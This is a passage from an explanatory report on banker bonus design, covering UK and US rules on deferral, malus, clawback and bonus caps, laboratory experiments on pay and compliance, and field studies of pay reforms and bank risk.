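The boss then fills in the scorecard, and the remuneration committee, a group of directors who oversee pay, approves the result. Suppose 60% of the bonus depends on the unit's profit and 40% on conduct, judged from file reviews and audit findings. Half marks for conduct would cost the manager £20,000. But a manager who barely passed the gateway and got no marks for conduct could still earn £60,000 for profit.

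A bank could instead multiply the two ratings. Half marks for conduct would then halve the whole bonus, costing the manager £50,000, and halve what the manager earns from each extra pound of profit. This penalises poor conduct more heavily, partly by weakening the reward for results among people who behave badly.

The committee can also cut the current year's bonus before the bank pays it if something has gone wrong, which is called an in-year adjustment. The committee would usually rely on a report from the chief risk officer, and it could cut the whole £100,000. *PS21/25* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority's latest revision of the UK rules, also requires banks to consider cutting the pay of accountable people further up the management chain, so the manager could lose money because of a loan officer's misconduct.

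Suppose the bank awards the manager the full £100,000 in early 2027. It must defer at least £40,000 for at least four years and pay at least £50,000 in shares or similar instruments. It could pay £50,000 in cash immediately, hand over £10,000 in shares that the manager has to keep for a year, and release the other £40,000 in shares at £10,000 a year from 2028 to 2031. The bank can make these payments without anyone reassessing the manager's work. If the share price halves, the manager loses half the value of the remaining shares, even if every mortgage the unit approved is sound.

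The same bonus could be exempt from deferral if the manager's fixed pay were higher. A bank may exempt people who earn no more than £660,000 in total and receive no more than 33% of that as a bonus. A £100,000 bonus is 40% of total pay for someone on fixed pay of £150,000, but 29% for someone on £250,000. The Prudential Regulation Authority kept the 33% test because people who depend more on their bonuses may have a stronger incentive to make imprudent decisions.

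Suppose that in mid-2029 the bank's auditors discover that the manager told staff to skip income checks in 2026. The bank has released two of the four deferred payments, so the committee can use malus to cancel the remaining £20,000. UK rules have long allowed malus for misbehaviour or material error, a serious failure of risk management, or a serious downturn in the bank's or unit's financial performance. So the committee could also cancel the £20,000 if a recession caused heavy losses on mortgages that the manager had checked properly.

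The manager may have more than £20,000 at stake. If the 2027 and 2028 bonuses were the same size, the bank would still hold £70,000 of them, which it can cut even though they relate to other years. A manager who had left soon after receiving the 2026 bonus could lose only the £20,000 through malus.

The committee can use clawback to demand the £80,000 that the manager has already received, but if the manager refuses, a court may have to decide. When the UK introduced clawback, regulators set a minimum period of seven years from the award, which here would run until early 2034. The grounds were misbehaviour, material error or a serious failure of risk management, but not a financial downturn alone.

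### What each tool rewards

| Tool | What the bank judges | When | What follows | What the tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct gateway | Whether behaviour met a minimum standard | End of the year | Bonus or no bonus | Judges conduct |
| Conduct part of a scorecard | How the employee worked | End of the year | A larger or smaller bonus | Judges conduct |
| Financial part of a scorecard | Profit or sales | End of the year | A larger or smaller bonus | Nothing; this is an ordinary outcome reward |
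| In-year adjustment | Misconduct or losses | Before the award | A cut to this year's bonus | Depends on the trigger |
| Deferral | Nothing by itself | Over several years | Later payment | Leaves time to judge results or conduct |
| Payment in shares | The value of the whole bank | Until the employee sells | Shares worth more or less | Judges results later |
| Malus | Misconduct, risk failures or losses | Before the bank releases deferred pay | Cancelled pay | Depends on the trigger |
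| Clawback on UK grounds | Misconduct, error or risk failures | Years after payment | Repayment | Mostly judges conduct |
| Clawback under section 954 | Whether the accounts were right | After a correction | Repayment of the excess | Corrects the measure of results |
| Bonus cap | Nothing | When the bank sets pay | A limit on the bonus | Weakens the reward for results |

Deferral and payment in shares mainly lengthen the period over which results affect pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority favours putting more shares into the deferred part of pay because their value is more sensitive to the bank's performance. That may restrain a chief executive, but someone who runs one lending unit has little influence on the share price, so shares add a good deal of luck to that person's pay and little information about their effort.

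Whether malus and clawback reward process depends on what triggers them, and the trigger in section 954 does not depend on conduct. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that a company must recover excess pay whether the accounts were wrong because of a mistake or misconduct. If an executive received $100,000 and the corrected profits would have justified only $70,000, the company must recover $30,000 even if the executive did nothing wrong. An executive who mistreated customers but reported profits accurately owes nothing under this rule.

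Malus and clawback for misconduct still usually depend on someone discovering a problem, and discovery often begins with losses or complaints. A manager who skipped income checks on loans that were all repaid might never lose any pay. In 2024 four US agencies proposed a rule under section 956 that would have made harm part of one of the tests. Banks could have recovered pay for at least seven years after an employee became entitled to it if the employee's misconduct had caused the institution significant financial or reputational harm.

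Only gateways and the conduct parts of scorecards reward process directly. Banks use them to assess everyone they cover each year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Their effect depends on their weight and on whether managers use the full range of marks. The Swiss regulator FINMA concluded that Credit Suisse's pay scheme took account of risk behaviour on paper, but that high risks and misconduct had very little effect on pay.

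### Why banks rarely reclaim bonuses

Banks find it much easier to withhold a bonus than to get one back through clawback. *Legal and regulatory challenges to the use of compensation tools* (Financial Stability Board, 2024) draws on a survey of regulators in the FSB's member jurisdictions and a workshop with banks, insurers and asset managers. Five of 23 jurisdictions reported a high level of difficulty with in-year adjustments, and only three did for malus. Clawback was the hardest tool to use. Firms at the workshop broadly agreed that it was overrated, and there was little evidence of its use.

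In some countries, labour law gives an employer no right to reclaim pay the employee has already received, whatever the contract says. Elsewhere, a court may have to decide how much the employee owes and how to treat the tax. The UK manager would have kept about £27,500 of the £50,000 in cash after income tax at 45%. If the bank recovered the full £50,000, the manager would have to cover the other £22,500 or reclaim it from the tax authority. Published cases have taken years, and a bank also has to trace people who have left. One firm at the workshop had won such cases, but legal costs and bad publicity can easily make a bank reluctant to try.

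The bank also needs proof. Losses are easy to see, but they have many causes, so it is hard to say how much one person contributed. Misconduct is easier to attribute to one person but difficult to establish years later. According to the Financial Stability Board, courts in southern Europe are more willing to enforce clawback when the bank can show guilt. That favours judging conduct, although regulators also want banks to use clawback when nobody intended harm.

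Malus avoids some of these problems because the bank still has the money. But labour law in some countries restricts it too, and directors have to be willing to use it. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, the remuneration committee knew about weaknesses in risk management but decided not to cut bonuses. The bank's executives already earned less than those at similar banks, and the committee feared that more of them would leave.

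Penalties can also make misconduct harder to find. Participants at the FSB's workshop warned that employees may not report incidents if a report could lead to a pay cut. They also said firms may raise fixed pay to make up for bonuses staff might lose. Both responses would weaken a scheme even if its written rules stayed the same.

Regulators face legal limits as well. FINMA spent years trying to bring Credit Suisse's pay into line with its long-term results but only partly succeeded. It avoided more forceful action because it expected to lose in court. In 2024 the Swiss government proposed giving FINMA a stronger legal basis for intervening on pay and creating a regime for holding individual senior managers responsible.

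### The UK rules in late 2026

The UK has loosened its rules on the size and timing of bonuses while tightening those on individual responsibility. Regulators removed the bonus cap on 31 October 2023. They argued that it had encouraged banks to raise fixed pay, which is hard to reduce in a downturn or cancel after misconduct. Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues (2025), lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, describe the October 2025 changes to bonus deferral as a continuation of the same programme.

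Those changes reduced the minimum deferral period for the most senior managers from seven years to four, the same as for other material risk takers. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* adds that the regulators abolished a requirement for senior managers to hold deferred shares for a further six to 12 months. Banks now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. On a £1 million bonus, they defer £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules.

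The regulators wanted simpler rules that were closer to those in other countries and would help UK banks attract staff. They also expected banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would make more pay subject to rules on risk and conduct. The UK shortened its minimum deferral period, whereas the FSB had reported a year earlier that nine jurisdictions had changed their deferral rules since 2021, mostly by lengthening the minimum period.

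The Prudential Regulation Authority chose a four-year minimum partly because of its own analysis of how long bad decisions take to come to light. Fewer than half of adverse outcomes emerged within three years and about 70% within four, so about 30% emerged after the new minimum period.

The payment schedule probably matters as much as the length of the deferral. More than a fifth of the outcomes became known between the third and fourth years. By then, a bank that pays out £40,000 in four equal annual payments has only £10,000 left to withhold. Under the old seven-year schedule for senior managers, payments could not start until the third year, so a bank making five equal payments would still have had £32,000.

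The regulators answer that banks must freeze unpaid awards while they investigate someone, and can cut that person's other bonuses. These safeguards are reasonable when the person is still at the bank, but they do little about someone who has left and already been paid in full.

In the same reform, the regulators tied senior managers' bonuses more closely to how well the managers deal with problems that supervisors identify. This is closer to a process reward, because the bank has to judge what the manager did about a known problem, perhaps before it causes a loss. Two respondents to the consultation warned that the change could encourage a "tick-list" mentality, which resembles the cosmetic compliance in the theoretical example.

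### The US rules in late 2026

The US still has no final rule under section 956, although Congress set a deadline of April 2011. The six agencies must act jointly, and their leaders disagree about whether to set broad principles or specific requirements. In 2024, the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, and three other agencies revived a 2016 proposal without the SEC or the Federal Reserve. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported in March 2025 that the FDIC had withdrawn the proposal. Later that year, the SEC moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025).

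In *Bank Regulation* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged all six regulators to finish the rule. In updates from February and March 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator had nothing new to report. The SEC had already told GAO that it could not act alone. US banks still have guidance from 2010, in which regulators asked them to balance risk and reward, make pay compatible with effective controls, and have their directors oversee pay.

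The case for a stricter rule grew after three large US banks failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank's bonuses encouraged excessive risk-taking for short-term gains, and suggested considering tougher minimum standards. But the Government Accountability Office found that executive pay at the three failed banks was similar to pay at comparable banks. Incentives made up a median of 86% of executives' pay at the failed banks and 83% at the others, and all the packages included features intended to limit risk. So bonus design alone probably doesn't explain the three failures, though it could have made the banks more fragile.

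In May 2026 the SEC also proposed changes that would let about 81% of public companies disclose much less about executive pay and stop holding advisory shareholder votes on it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would usually reduce the number of executives whose pay a company must report from at least five to two. The SEC says it aims to lower compliance costs and focus disclosure on information that matters to investors.

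Neither proposal was final in late November 2026, so the existing requirements still applied. If the SEC adopts the November proposal in 2027, most companies will first have to follow it in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). The proposal covers how companies disclose clawbacks, but the SEC did not list the clawback rule itself among those it would amend. National Law Review reports that a panellist at the SEC's 2025 roundtable on executive pay called that rule a trainwreck waiting to happen, because an innocent executive might resign and fight the company in court rather than return the money.

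## What do experiments on pay and risk-taking show?

In laboratory experiments, finance professionals follow risk rules more often on fixed pay than on pay that rises with profit, and loan officers lend more carefully when their pay depends on repayment. There is much less evidence that paying people to follow the rules works. In the main experiment on conduct-linked pay, people complied less than they did on fixed pay, but that comparison can't show whether conduct-linked pay is better or worse than an ordinary bonus.

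### Removing the bonus

Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019), in *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, tested how finance professionals behave when higher profits no longer earn them more pay. They recruited 269 people with the help of an Australian professional body, the Financial Services Institute of Australasia (FINSIA). FINSIA (2017) describes a one-hour session in which each participant could make up to 60 investments, after some simple analysis with a calculator. A risk policy limited how much any one investment could lose. According to PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study*, 20 of the 60 investments broke the limit, and the researchers told participants that they would check 20% of transactions and penalise any violations they found.

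Some participants earned more as the expected profit on their investments rose, while others received a fixed payment. Fixed pay increased the share of people who consistently complied by up to 25.1 percentage points. People on fixed pay also made just as many compliant investments, so the researchers found no loss of productivity. However, that measure excludes the profit from forbidden investments, which would matter to a bank that cared only about this year's income.

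The audit rate, the share of decisions that someone checks for compliance, helps explain the result. Suppose a forbidden investment adds $1 to a participant's pay, and participants who are caught keep the dollar but pay a fine. With a 20% audit rate, the fine must exceed $5 for rule-breakers to lose money on average. On fixed pay, the same investment adds nothing, so even a tiny fine makes it a bad choice. Fixed pay therefore makes compliance depend less on how often the employer checks, because it weakens the reward for results while leaving the way the employer judges conduct unchanged.

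The researchers also described participants' manager and co-workers as focused on either profit or risk. The risk-focused description raised the share of people who complied by 16.3 percentage points. Pay and culture may be hard to separate in practice. In a thesis based on the same experiment, Tam (2017) found that profit-linked pay seemed to reduce compliance partly by changing how compliant participants thought others were. But the influence could also run the other way, because people who break rules may like to think that everyone else does too.

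### Adding compliance to the bonus

Regulators more often ask banks to count conduct alongside sales when setting bonuses than to abolish bonuses. *Scorecards, gateways and rankings* (Sheedy, Zhang and Steffan, 2022) tested two ways of including conduct in pay with 318 finance professionals. Participants could make up to 60 transactions in 20 minutes, but following company policy meant turning down some profitable ones. One group received a flat payment. A second was paid on a simplified scorecard that counted both the number of transactions and compliance. A third had to pass a conduct gateway, complying well enough to qualify for performance pay. The researchers counted transactions exactly but measured compliance imperfectly, as a bank would have to.

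Both forms of conduct-linked pay led to worse compliance than fixed pay. In what appear to be early results, Investor Daily reported compliance rates of 75% under fixed pay, 62% under the scorecard and 51% under the gateway. Sheedy wrote in The Conversation that the proportion of people who consistently followed the rules fell by 16% under the scorecard. Among people who sometimes broke the rules, compliance fell by 24%. Productivity gains were mixed.

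The gateway's poor result is surprising, because someone who fails a gateway can lose the whole bonus. It may have done poorly because a minimum standard matters only to people who are close to it. Someone who expects to pass comfortably can break a few rules and still get the bonus, and someone who expects to fail has no bonus to protect. Imperfect checks weaken the incentive further, since a person who breaks the rules may still pass.

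Compared with a flat payment, the scorecard gave participants a reason to trade more as well as a reason to comply. The drop in compliance suggests that the reward for volume outweighed the reward for compliance, as a generous sales commission outweighs a small diligence bonus in the theoretical example. The experiment doesn't show that participants would have complied more if they had been paid for volume alone, because the researchers didn't test that kind of bonus against the scorecard.

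One of the researchers used the result to advise a regulator. *Submission to APRA's Consultation* (2019) urged the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority to drop its planned limits on financial measures in bonuses and rely on deferral and malus instead. Part of the argument is strong, because conduct is hard to measure in the short term and customers are often poor judges of it. In a study by Australia's securities regulator, 86% of customers thought the financial advice they had received was good, while experts rated only 3% of it as good. The submission also warned that staff would learn to fake the measures, which would leave managers with worse information. But a bank that followed this advice could base bonuses on financial measures alone, and the scorecard experiment gives no reason to think that would be safer.

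In the earlier experiment, profit-linked pay reduced the share of people who complied by up to 25 points. In the later one, the reported compliance rate was 13 points lower under the scorecard and 24 points lower under the gateway. This is only weak evidence that the scorecard did some good and the gateway almost none, because the sessions differed in length and the two sets of figures may not measure compliance in the same way.

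Some participants expected to learn how their output and compliance compared with their peers'. They became more productive. The number who consistently complied didn't change, but people who sometimes broke the rules broke them more often. An earlier version of the paper, *Scorecards, Rankings and Gateways*, also reports that people who thought their peers complied were more likely to comply themselves, whatever their pay scheme.

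### Paying loan officers for repayment

An employer can also keep paying for results but choose a better result. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested this with about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, half of whom had at least ten years of experience. The officers reviewed real applications for unsecured small-business loans that a lender had already processed, and saw only what the lender had known at the time. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay officers for loan performance without waiting. They collected 14,675 lending decisions over about a year.

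Each session contained six applications. Four were for loans that the borrowers had repaid, one was for a loan that had defaulted, and one was an application that the lender had rejected. The officers didn't know this mix. The researchers randomly assigned them to different pay schemes, including these three:

| Pay in rupees | Baseline | High-powered | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved loan that performs | 20 | 50 | 20 |
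| Approved loan that defaults | 0 | −100 | 20 |
| Declined loan | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for approving all six | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Total for approving only the four good loans | 100 | 200 | 80 |

The last two rows, calculated from the payments by counting the rejected application as a bad loan, show how much each scheme rewards good judgement. Under the high-powered scheme, an officer who approves everything or declines everything earns no bonus. Under volume pay, declining the two bad loans costs the officer 40 rupees. An officer who cares only about money should approve a loan under the baseline scheme if its chance of being repaid is above 50%, and under the high-powered scheme if it is above 67%. Under volume pay, the same officer should approve every loan and has no financial reason to read the files.

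The officers responded, but less drastically than that. They approved 71% of loans under the baseline scheme and about 8 percentage points more under volume pay, so they still declined about a fifth of applications even though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Professional habits probably explain some of this, and concern about what others would think of them may also play a part.

High-powered pay made the officers more careful without making them much more reluctant to lend. They read about 0.4 more sections of each file, against an average of about five. When the researchers charged 3 rupees for most sections, the increase was 0.8 to 1.2 sections, against an average of about four. Total approvals fell by less than 4 percentage points, but approvals of loans that had gone bad fell by 11 points. The 11-point estimate shrank to 6 points, which could be due to chance, when the analysis allowed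 for differences between individual officers and loans. The bank would have earned $149 to $176 more on each approved loan.

The researchers recorded how much of the files each officer read, but none of these schemes based pay on it, because a bank usually can't observe that effort. A better outcome measure was therefore enough to encourage more careful work.

The high-powered scheme also offered much larger rewards and penalties than the baseline, so the comparison can't separate the effect of measuring repayment from the effect of raising the stakes. And the scheme worked in favourable conditions, since the officers didn't have to find customers or gather information from them, and screening therefore didn't take time from other important tasks. Over 90% of defaults on these loans occurred within five months, while a bank that sells 25-year mortgages would have to wait far longer to learn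 as much.

#### Did volume pay distort the officers' judgement of risk?

Officers also rated each applicant's credit risk from 0 to 100. These ratings didn't affect their pay, and the researchers told them that nobody at their bank would see the ratings. Cole and colleagues nevertheless report that officers on volume pay rated loans as much as 0.3 standard deviations safer. This would be a serious problem for a bank that uses such ratings to monitor its lending, because its loans would look safer just as they were becoming riskier.

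This could happen in several ways. Officers may search less carefully and so find fewer warning signs. They may also want their ratings to agree with their decisions, in case someone notices that they approved a loan they considered bad. Or they may prefer to believe that the loans they are being paid to approve are sound.

The size of the effect is doubtful, though. The paper's main estimate is 0.14 standard deviations and is only weakly significant. It falls to 0.006 when the analysis controls for differences between officers and between loans, and the margin of error makes an effect above about 0.1 unlikely. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that volume pay changed which loans officers approved than that it changed how they judged the loans.

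### Delay with and without more checking

When Cole and colleagues paid the same bonuses 90 days later in some sessions, screening effort fell by 5% to 14%. When officers had to pay for information, immediate high-powered pay led them to buy about 0.8 more sections than under the baseline scheme, after allowing for differences between officers and loans. With the delay, that increase almost disappeared.

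The delay gave the researchers no new information, since they knew from the start how every loan had turned out. Officers had to wait for the same money, and they appear to have valued it less. The effect of the delay therefore depended on whether the bonus had been encouraging the right behaviour. Delaying the baseline bonus, which rewarded repayment, reduced the bank's profit by $144 per approved loan. Delaying volume pay seemed to help. In the sessions where information cost money, officers on immediate volume pay earned the bank $166 less per approved loan than officers on the baseline, and the shortfall was $55 when the volume bonus came later. That improvement was borderline statistically significant.

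Deferral worked better in an experiment by Sheedy, Zhang and Liao (2023), reported in *Deferred pay*. Radical Compliance's *Study*, a summary for compliance staff, describes a mock financial firm where students and finance professionals competed to complete as many transactions as they could within company policy. Part of their deferred pay depended on whether they had followed that policy. Longer deferral significantly reduced misconduct.

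Deferral in this experiment came with more monitoring, which is the important difference from the experiment by Cole and colleagues. The researchers assumed that a firm misses some violations at first and needs time to find them, so it should hold back some pay while it looks. Their deferred scheme rewarded the process but judged it later, whereas Cole and colleagues only delayed a reward for outcomes.

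Delaying a bonus adds deterrence only if the firm uses the extra time to make more checks. Suppose again that a violation adds $1 to a bonus and that the firm checks 20% of transactions once. The fine has to exceed $5 to deter an employee who cares only about money. Delaying both the bonus and the fine by a year doesn't change this, because the employee discounts both by the same proportion. But if the firm uses the year to make three more random checks at the same rate, its chance of catching the violation rises from 20% to 59%, and a fine of about $1.70 is enough. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the violation. Four reviews of the same misleading file might find no more than one review would.

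Sheedy and her co-authors also let participants choose between performance pay now and a larger amount later. They expected people who follow the rules to prefer deferral, because more scrutiny would stop rule-breakers from outranking them. The more productive participants tended to choose deferral. Productive people can expect to rank highly without cheating, so they have less to fear from an audit.

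This kind of self-selection can make a pay scheme look more effective than it is. Suppose 60 of a bank's 100 employees always comply, and the other 40 break the rules on a quarter of their deals. If the 60 choose deferred pay and the 40 choose immediate pay, the deferred group will have a perfect record although nobody has changed their behaviour. The bank could still benefit if deferral attracted careful employees. But unless every bank adopted similar rules, the other 40 could move to a competitor that paid immediately, and customers as a whole would gain little.

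Cole and colleagues also tested something closer to clawback. They gave some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which the officers could lose by approving bad loans. The 100-rupee penalty could therefore take money even from officers who had earned nothing else in the session. These officers bought slightly more information than others on the high-powered scheme, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the bank's profit didn't clearly improve. Only about $4.50 was at risk, so this is weak evidence about how someone would behave if they might have to repay a year's bonus.

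### Caps, malus and high targets

Researchers at the Bank of England and the London School of Economics studied how the same regulatory tools affect risk-taking. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, asked participants to choose investments for an imaginary bank. The 392 participants were all master's students, according to Guerdon Associates' *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?* (2019).

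Each participant first chose one of six assets for an imaginary inheritance, with no bonus at stake. The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to one of three bonus schemes and asked them to choose from the same assets on behalf of the bank. The first group earned a bonus proportional to any positive return and lost nothing if the return was negative. The second group had the same bonus with a cap. The third group's bonus was subject to malus, which cancelled it if the asset made a loss in the following period.

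Students on the proportional bonus took more risk for the bank than they had with the inheritance. Those with a cap or malus chose high-risk assets less often than those on the proportional bonus. The cap weakened the reward for very good results, and malus extended the period over which results counted, but neither depended on how the students made their decisions.

These differences largely disappeared, and were no longer statistically significant, when the students had to reach a high target to earn any bonus. All three groups became more likely to choose high-risk assets. An invented example shows why. A safe asset always returns 4%. A risky one gains 12% or loses 8% in each period, with equal probability, so it returns 2% on average. The bonus is £1 for each percentage point of positive return.

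| Average bonus | Safe asset | Risky asset | Safe asset, target of 8% | Risky asset, target of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional bonus | £4 | £6 | £0 | £6 |
| Capped at £5 | £4 | £2.50 | £0 | £2.50 |
| Malus after a later loss | £4 | £3 | £0 | £3 |

Without a target, the cap and malus both make the safe asset the better choice. With the target, the safe asset can never earn a bonus, so the risky one is better under all three schemes, even though the cap and malus still reduce what a gamble pays.

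Competition with colleagues can have the same effect. *Does bonus cap curb risk taking?* (Harris, Tanaka and Soane, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 253 participants, who took more risk when their bonus depended on outperforming their peers than when it depended only on their own results. The cap and malus reduced risk-taking when participants were paid only on their own results, but had much weaker effects when they competed. Someone who has to beat a group of colleagues benefits from an unusually high return and loses little by finishing last instead of in the middle.

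Participants became more cautious when the researchers added a rule that they could earn a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. The bonus still rewarded an outcome, but the rule restored participants' incentive to avoid losses. Like the loan-officer experiment, this suggests that an employer can reduce harmful risk-taking by choosing more carefully which results to reward, without observing how anyone works.

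Students also put in less effort under the cap. In the 2018 experiment, they could reveal up to 24 more assets by solving tedious sums. Harris and colleagues report that students on the proportional bonus attempted 11.5 sums on average, compared with 10.3 under malus and 8.8 under the cap. About 19% of the capped group attempted none, roughly twice the share in the proportional group. Effort did not differ significantly between malus and the proportional bonus. A cap might therefore discourage bankers from looking for better projects as well as from taking bad risks.

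### From the laboratory to a bank

The experiments changed different things, and only two of them rewarded conduct through pay.

| Change in pay | What it altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay instead of profit-linked pay | Removed the reward for results | More compliance |
| Scorecard or gateway instead of fixed pay | Rewarded results and conduct together | Less compliance |
| Repayment with penalties instead of a weak repayment bonus | Made the reward for good results stronger | More screening, fewer bad loans |
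| The same bonus 90 days later | Weakened the reward | Less screening |
| Deferred pay with more monitoring | Judged conduct later and more closely | Less misconduct |
| Bonus cap | Weakened the reward for very good results | Less risk, less effort |
| Malus after a loss | Judged results over a longer period | Less risk |
| Pay for beating peers or a high target | Rewarded only very good results | More risk |

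The experiments show most clearly that people respond to the whole pay scheme, not to its safeguards in isolation. A cap can reduce risk-taking under one bonus formula and do almost nothing under another. A bank could therefore follow every rule on deferral and malus and still encourage gambling through its targets. It might not even need targets. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) describes an earlier theoretical model in which banks can restore excessive risk-taking despite clawback by making bonuses rise more than proportionally with returns.

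Banks can also respond to regulation in ways that laboratory participants cannot. The second Bank of England experiment limited participants' total pay as well as the ratio of bonus to fixed pay. The European Union's bonus cap limited only the ratio, so a bank could comply by raising salaries. A 2020 Reuters report by Jones presented the experiment as evidence that the cap can curb excessive risk-taking, but Harris and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the cap as regulators designed it.

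Laboratory stakes are small and brief. Participants might lose a few pounds or dollars, but they don't risk their careers, and nobody loses a home because of a bad loan. The loan officers' behaviour suggests that career prospects affect effort. In the sessions where information cost money, a 60-year-old officer read about 10% less of each file than a 30-year-old, perhaps because younger officers had more to gain from a good reputation. Differences between individuals were larger. Officers in the top quarter for effort read at least 45% more than those in the bottom quarter. A few sessions can't show whether a pay scheme gradually changes which kinds of officer join a bank, stay there and win promotion.

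Using professionals makes the results more relevant but doesn't remove these problems. The Bank of England studies relied on students, who may never have worked under a bonus scheme or followed a risk policy. Cole and colleagues used loan officers doing a familiar task, and the Australian researchers mostly used finance professionals. But even experienced bankers know that their decisions in a laboratory don't affect real borrowers.

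Short experiments probably also make process rewards look easier to run than they are. In the Australian task, participants could use a calculator to check whether an investment broke the limit, and they had little chance to hide a violation. At a bank, an employee can spend months learning what reviewers look for and then produce files that look right, so audits may become less effective over time. However, a bank can record someone's conduct over several years, while a researcher has very little to judge from a 20-minute session.

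A better test of conduct pay would keep the volume bonus the same, pay some participants extra for compliance, and vary both the size of that payment and the audit rate. Several sizes are needed because, as in the theoretical example, a modest payment might have no effect even if a larger one would work.

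## Does deferring or reclaiming bonuses reduce harm in practice?

Some studies find that banks became less risky after regulators changed the rules on bonuses. Others find no effect or the opposite. Few of these studies measure misconduct. Clawback is especially hard to assess because banks hardly ever use it.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a banker can earn a bonus of 200 honestly or 300 by breaking the rules, and the bank claws back the whole 300 if it finds out. If the bank claws back the bonus only one time in ten, the expected loss is 30. Breaking the rules then still leaves the banker 70 better off on average, even though the penalty is three times the extra 100.

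To deter a banker who cares only about money, the bank would need a penalty above 1,000 or a better than one-in-three chance of reclaiming the 300. It can't claw back 1,000 when it has paid only 300, so it has to improve its chances. In general, if misconduct raises a bonus from B to B + G, and the bank reclaims all of it with probability p, the misconduct stops paying only when

p > G / (B + G)

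The right-hand side is the share of the bonus that came from misconduct. If misconduct adds a tenth to the bonus, a chance of clawback just over 9% is enough to deter it, but if misconduct doubles the bonus, the chance has to exceed 50%. So a clawback that covers only one year's bonus is least effective against misconduct that greatly increases the bonus.

A one-in-ten chance of recovery may also be optimistic. The bank has to discover the misconduct, establish who was responsible, decide to act and then recover the money. If it has an even chance of success at each of the first three stages and an 80% chance at the last, it recovers the money 10% of the time. If this takes five years and the banker discounts future money by 15% a year, the expected loss is worth only about 15 today.

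Malus removes the recovery stage, which raises the chance of success to 12.5%. But the bank can cancel only what it still holds. If it deferred 40% of the 300 and acts before releasing any of that, it can cancel 120, so the employee's expected loss is 15. Deferring more of the bonus or checking more often would increase that loss. The experiment in which deferral reduced misconduct relied heavily on checking. Ruigrok and Lin (2023) note in *Regulating Executive Remuneration at Swiss Global Systemically Important Banks*, a report for the Swiss government, that the experiment's enhanced monitoring meant an audit rate of 90%. At that rate, a penalty of 112 is enough to deter a gain of 100, but few banks could check 90% of what their staff do.

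These sums leave out conscience, dismissal and prosecution, all of which deter people too. They also assume that the banker knows the odds.

### Did the pay rules make banks less risky?

Most field studies compare the change in risk at banks affected by a reform with the change elsewhere over the same period. The choice of comparison group matters a lot because regulators were also raising capital requirements and supervising banks more closely after the crisis.

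Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared UK banks with other UK companies after the 2010 pay code introduced mandatory deferral. They looked at systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one institution spreads through the financial system. After 2010, both groups contributed more to systemic risk and became more sensitive to it, but the increase was smaller at the banks, as regulators had hoped. Chief executives also left UK banks voluntarily more often than they left other companies.

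De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deregulating Banker Pay* that the effect on systemic risk disappears when UK banks are compared with EU or US banks instead of other UK companies. It is hard to know which comparison to trust. Other UK companies didn't face the new capital rules for banks, so using them may attribute the effects of other reforms to the pay code. EU banks came under similar pay rules at about the same time, so comparing UK banks with them may hide a real effect.

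Cerasi and colleagues (2020) compared banks in countries that adopted the Financial Stability Board's pay standards with banks in countries that didn't. They found some evidence that top executives' pay became more closely linked to the risks their banks took, according to *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022). That suggests the standards changed incentives, but it doesn't show that the executives behaved differently.

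The most favourable results come from the US. Da, James and Palia (2025), in *Impact of Increased Regulatory Focus on CEO Pay and Bank Risk*, studied 216 banks from 2000 to 2019. Before 2010, some chief executives held many stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Options become more valuable when the share price swings widely, because the holder gains from a rise but doesn't have to buy after a fall. The researchers expected regulators to put most pressure on the banks whose chief executives stood to gain most from such swings, so they compared those banks with the rest.

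After 2009, the more exposed banks cut their chief executives' ordinary options by about $1.3 million a year relative to other banks, and increased awards of shares that depended on meeting performance targets by about $1.4 million. They also became more likely to ban executives from hedging, which means buying protection against a fall in the bank's shares and so avoiding the risk the award was meant to impose.

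Da and colleagues estimate that a typical change (one standard deviation) in any of these features reduced the volatility of a bank's share price by between 9.5% and 12.3%. The reduction came from lower risk specific to the bank rather than lower exposure to the market as a whole. The banks' expected losses on the stock market's worst days also fell, and their performance didn't get worse.

This is decent evidence that pay affects risk, but not that deferral or clawback reduces it. Neither the amount of deferred pay nor the time executives had to wait for their awards changed significantly at the more exposed banks. Da and colleagues write that the Dodd-Frank Act required large banks to defer 60% of bonuses, but according to GAO, the agencies never finished that rule. The study didn't examine clawback. The changes it did find made pay depend less on big swings in the share price and more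 on long-term results, so they changed how banks rewarded outcomes without adding a reward for conduct.

The effect of pay is also hard to separate from everything else that happened to these banks. The more exposed group included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, which faced some of the closest supervision after the crisis. Da and colleagues allowed for bank size, bailout money and stress tests, and found no similar effect when they compared large banks with small ones. But their method still means attributing any remaining difference between the groups after 2009 to pay. Several features of pay also changed together, so they couldn't tell how much each one mattered.

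### What happened when the bonus cap came and went

The EU's bonus cap weakened the reward for results, and the UK strengthened that reward again when it removed the cap. If large bonuses cause excessive risk-taking, risk should have fallen after the cap was introduced and risen in the UK after it was removed.

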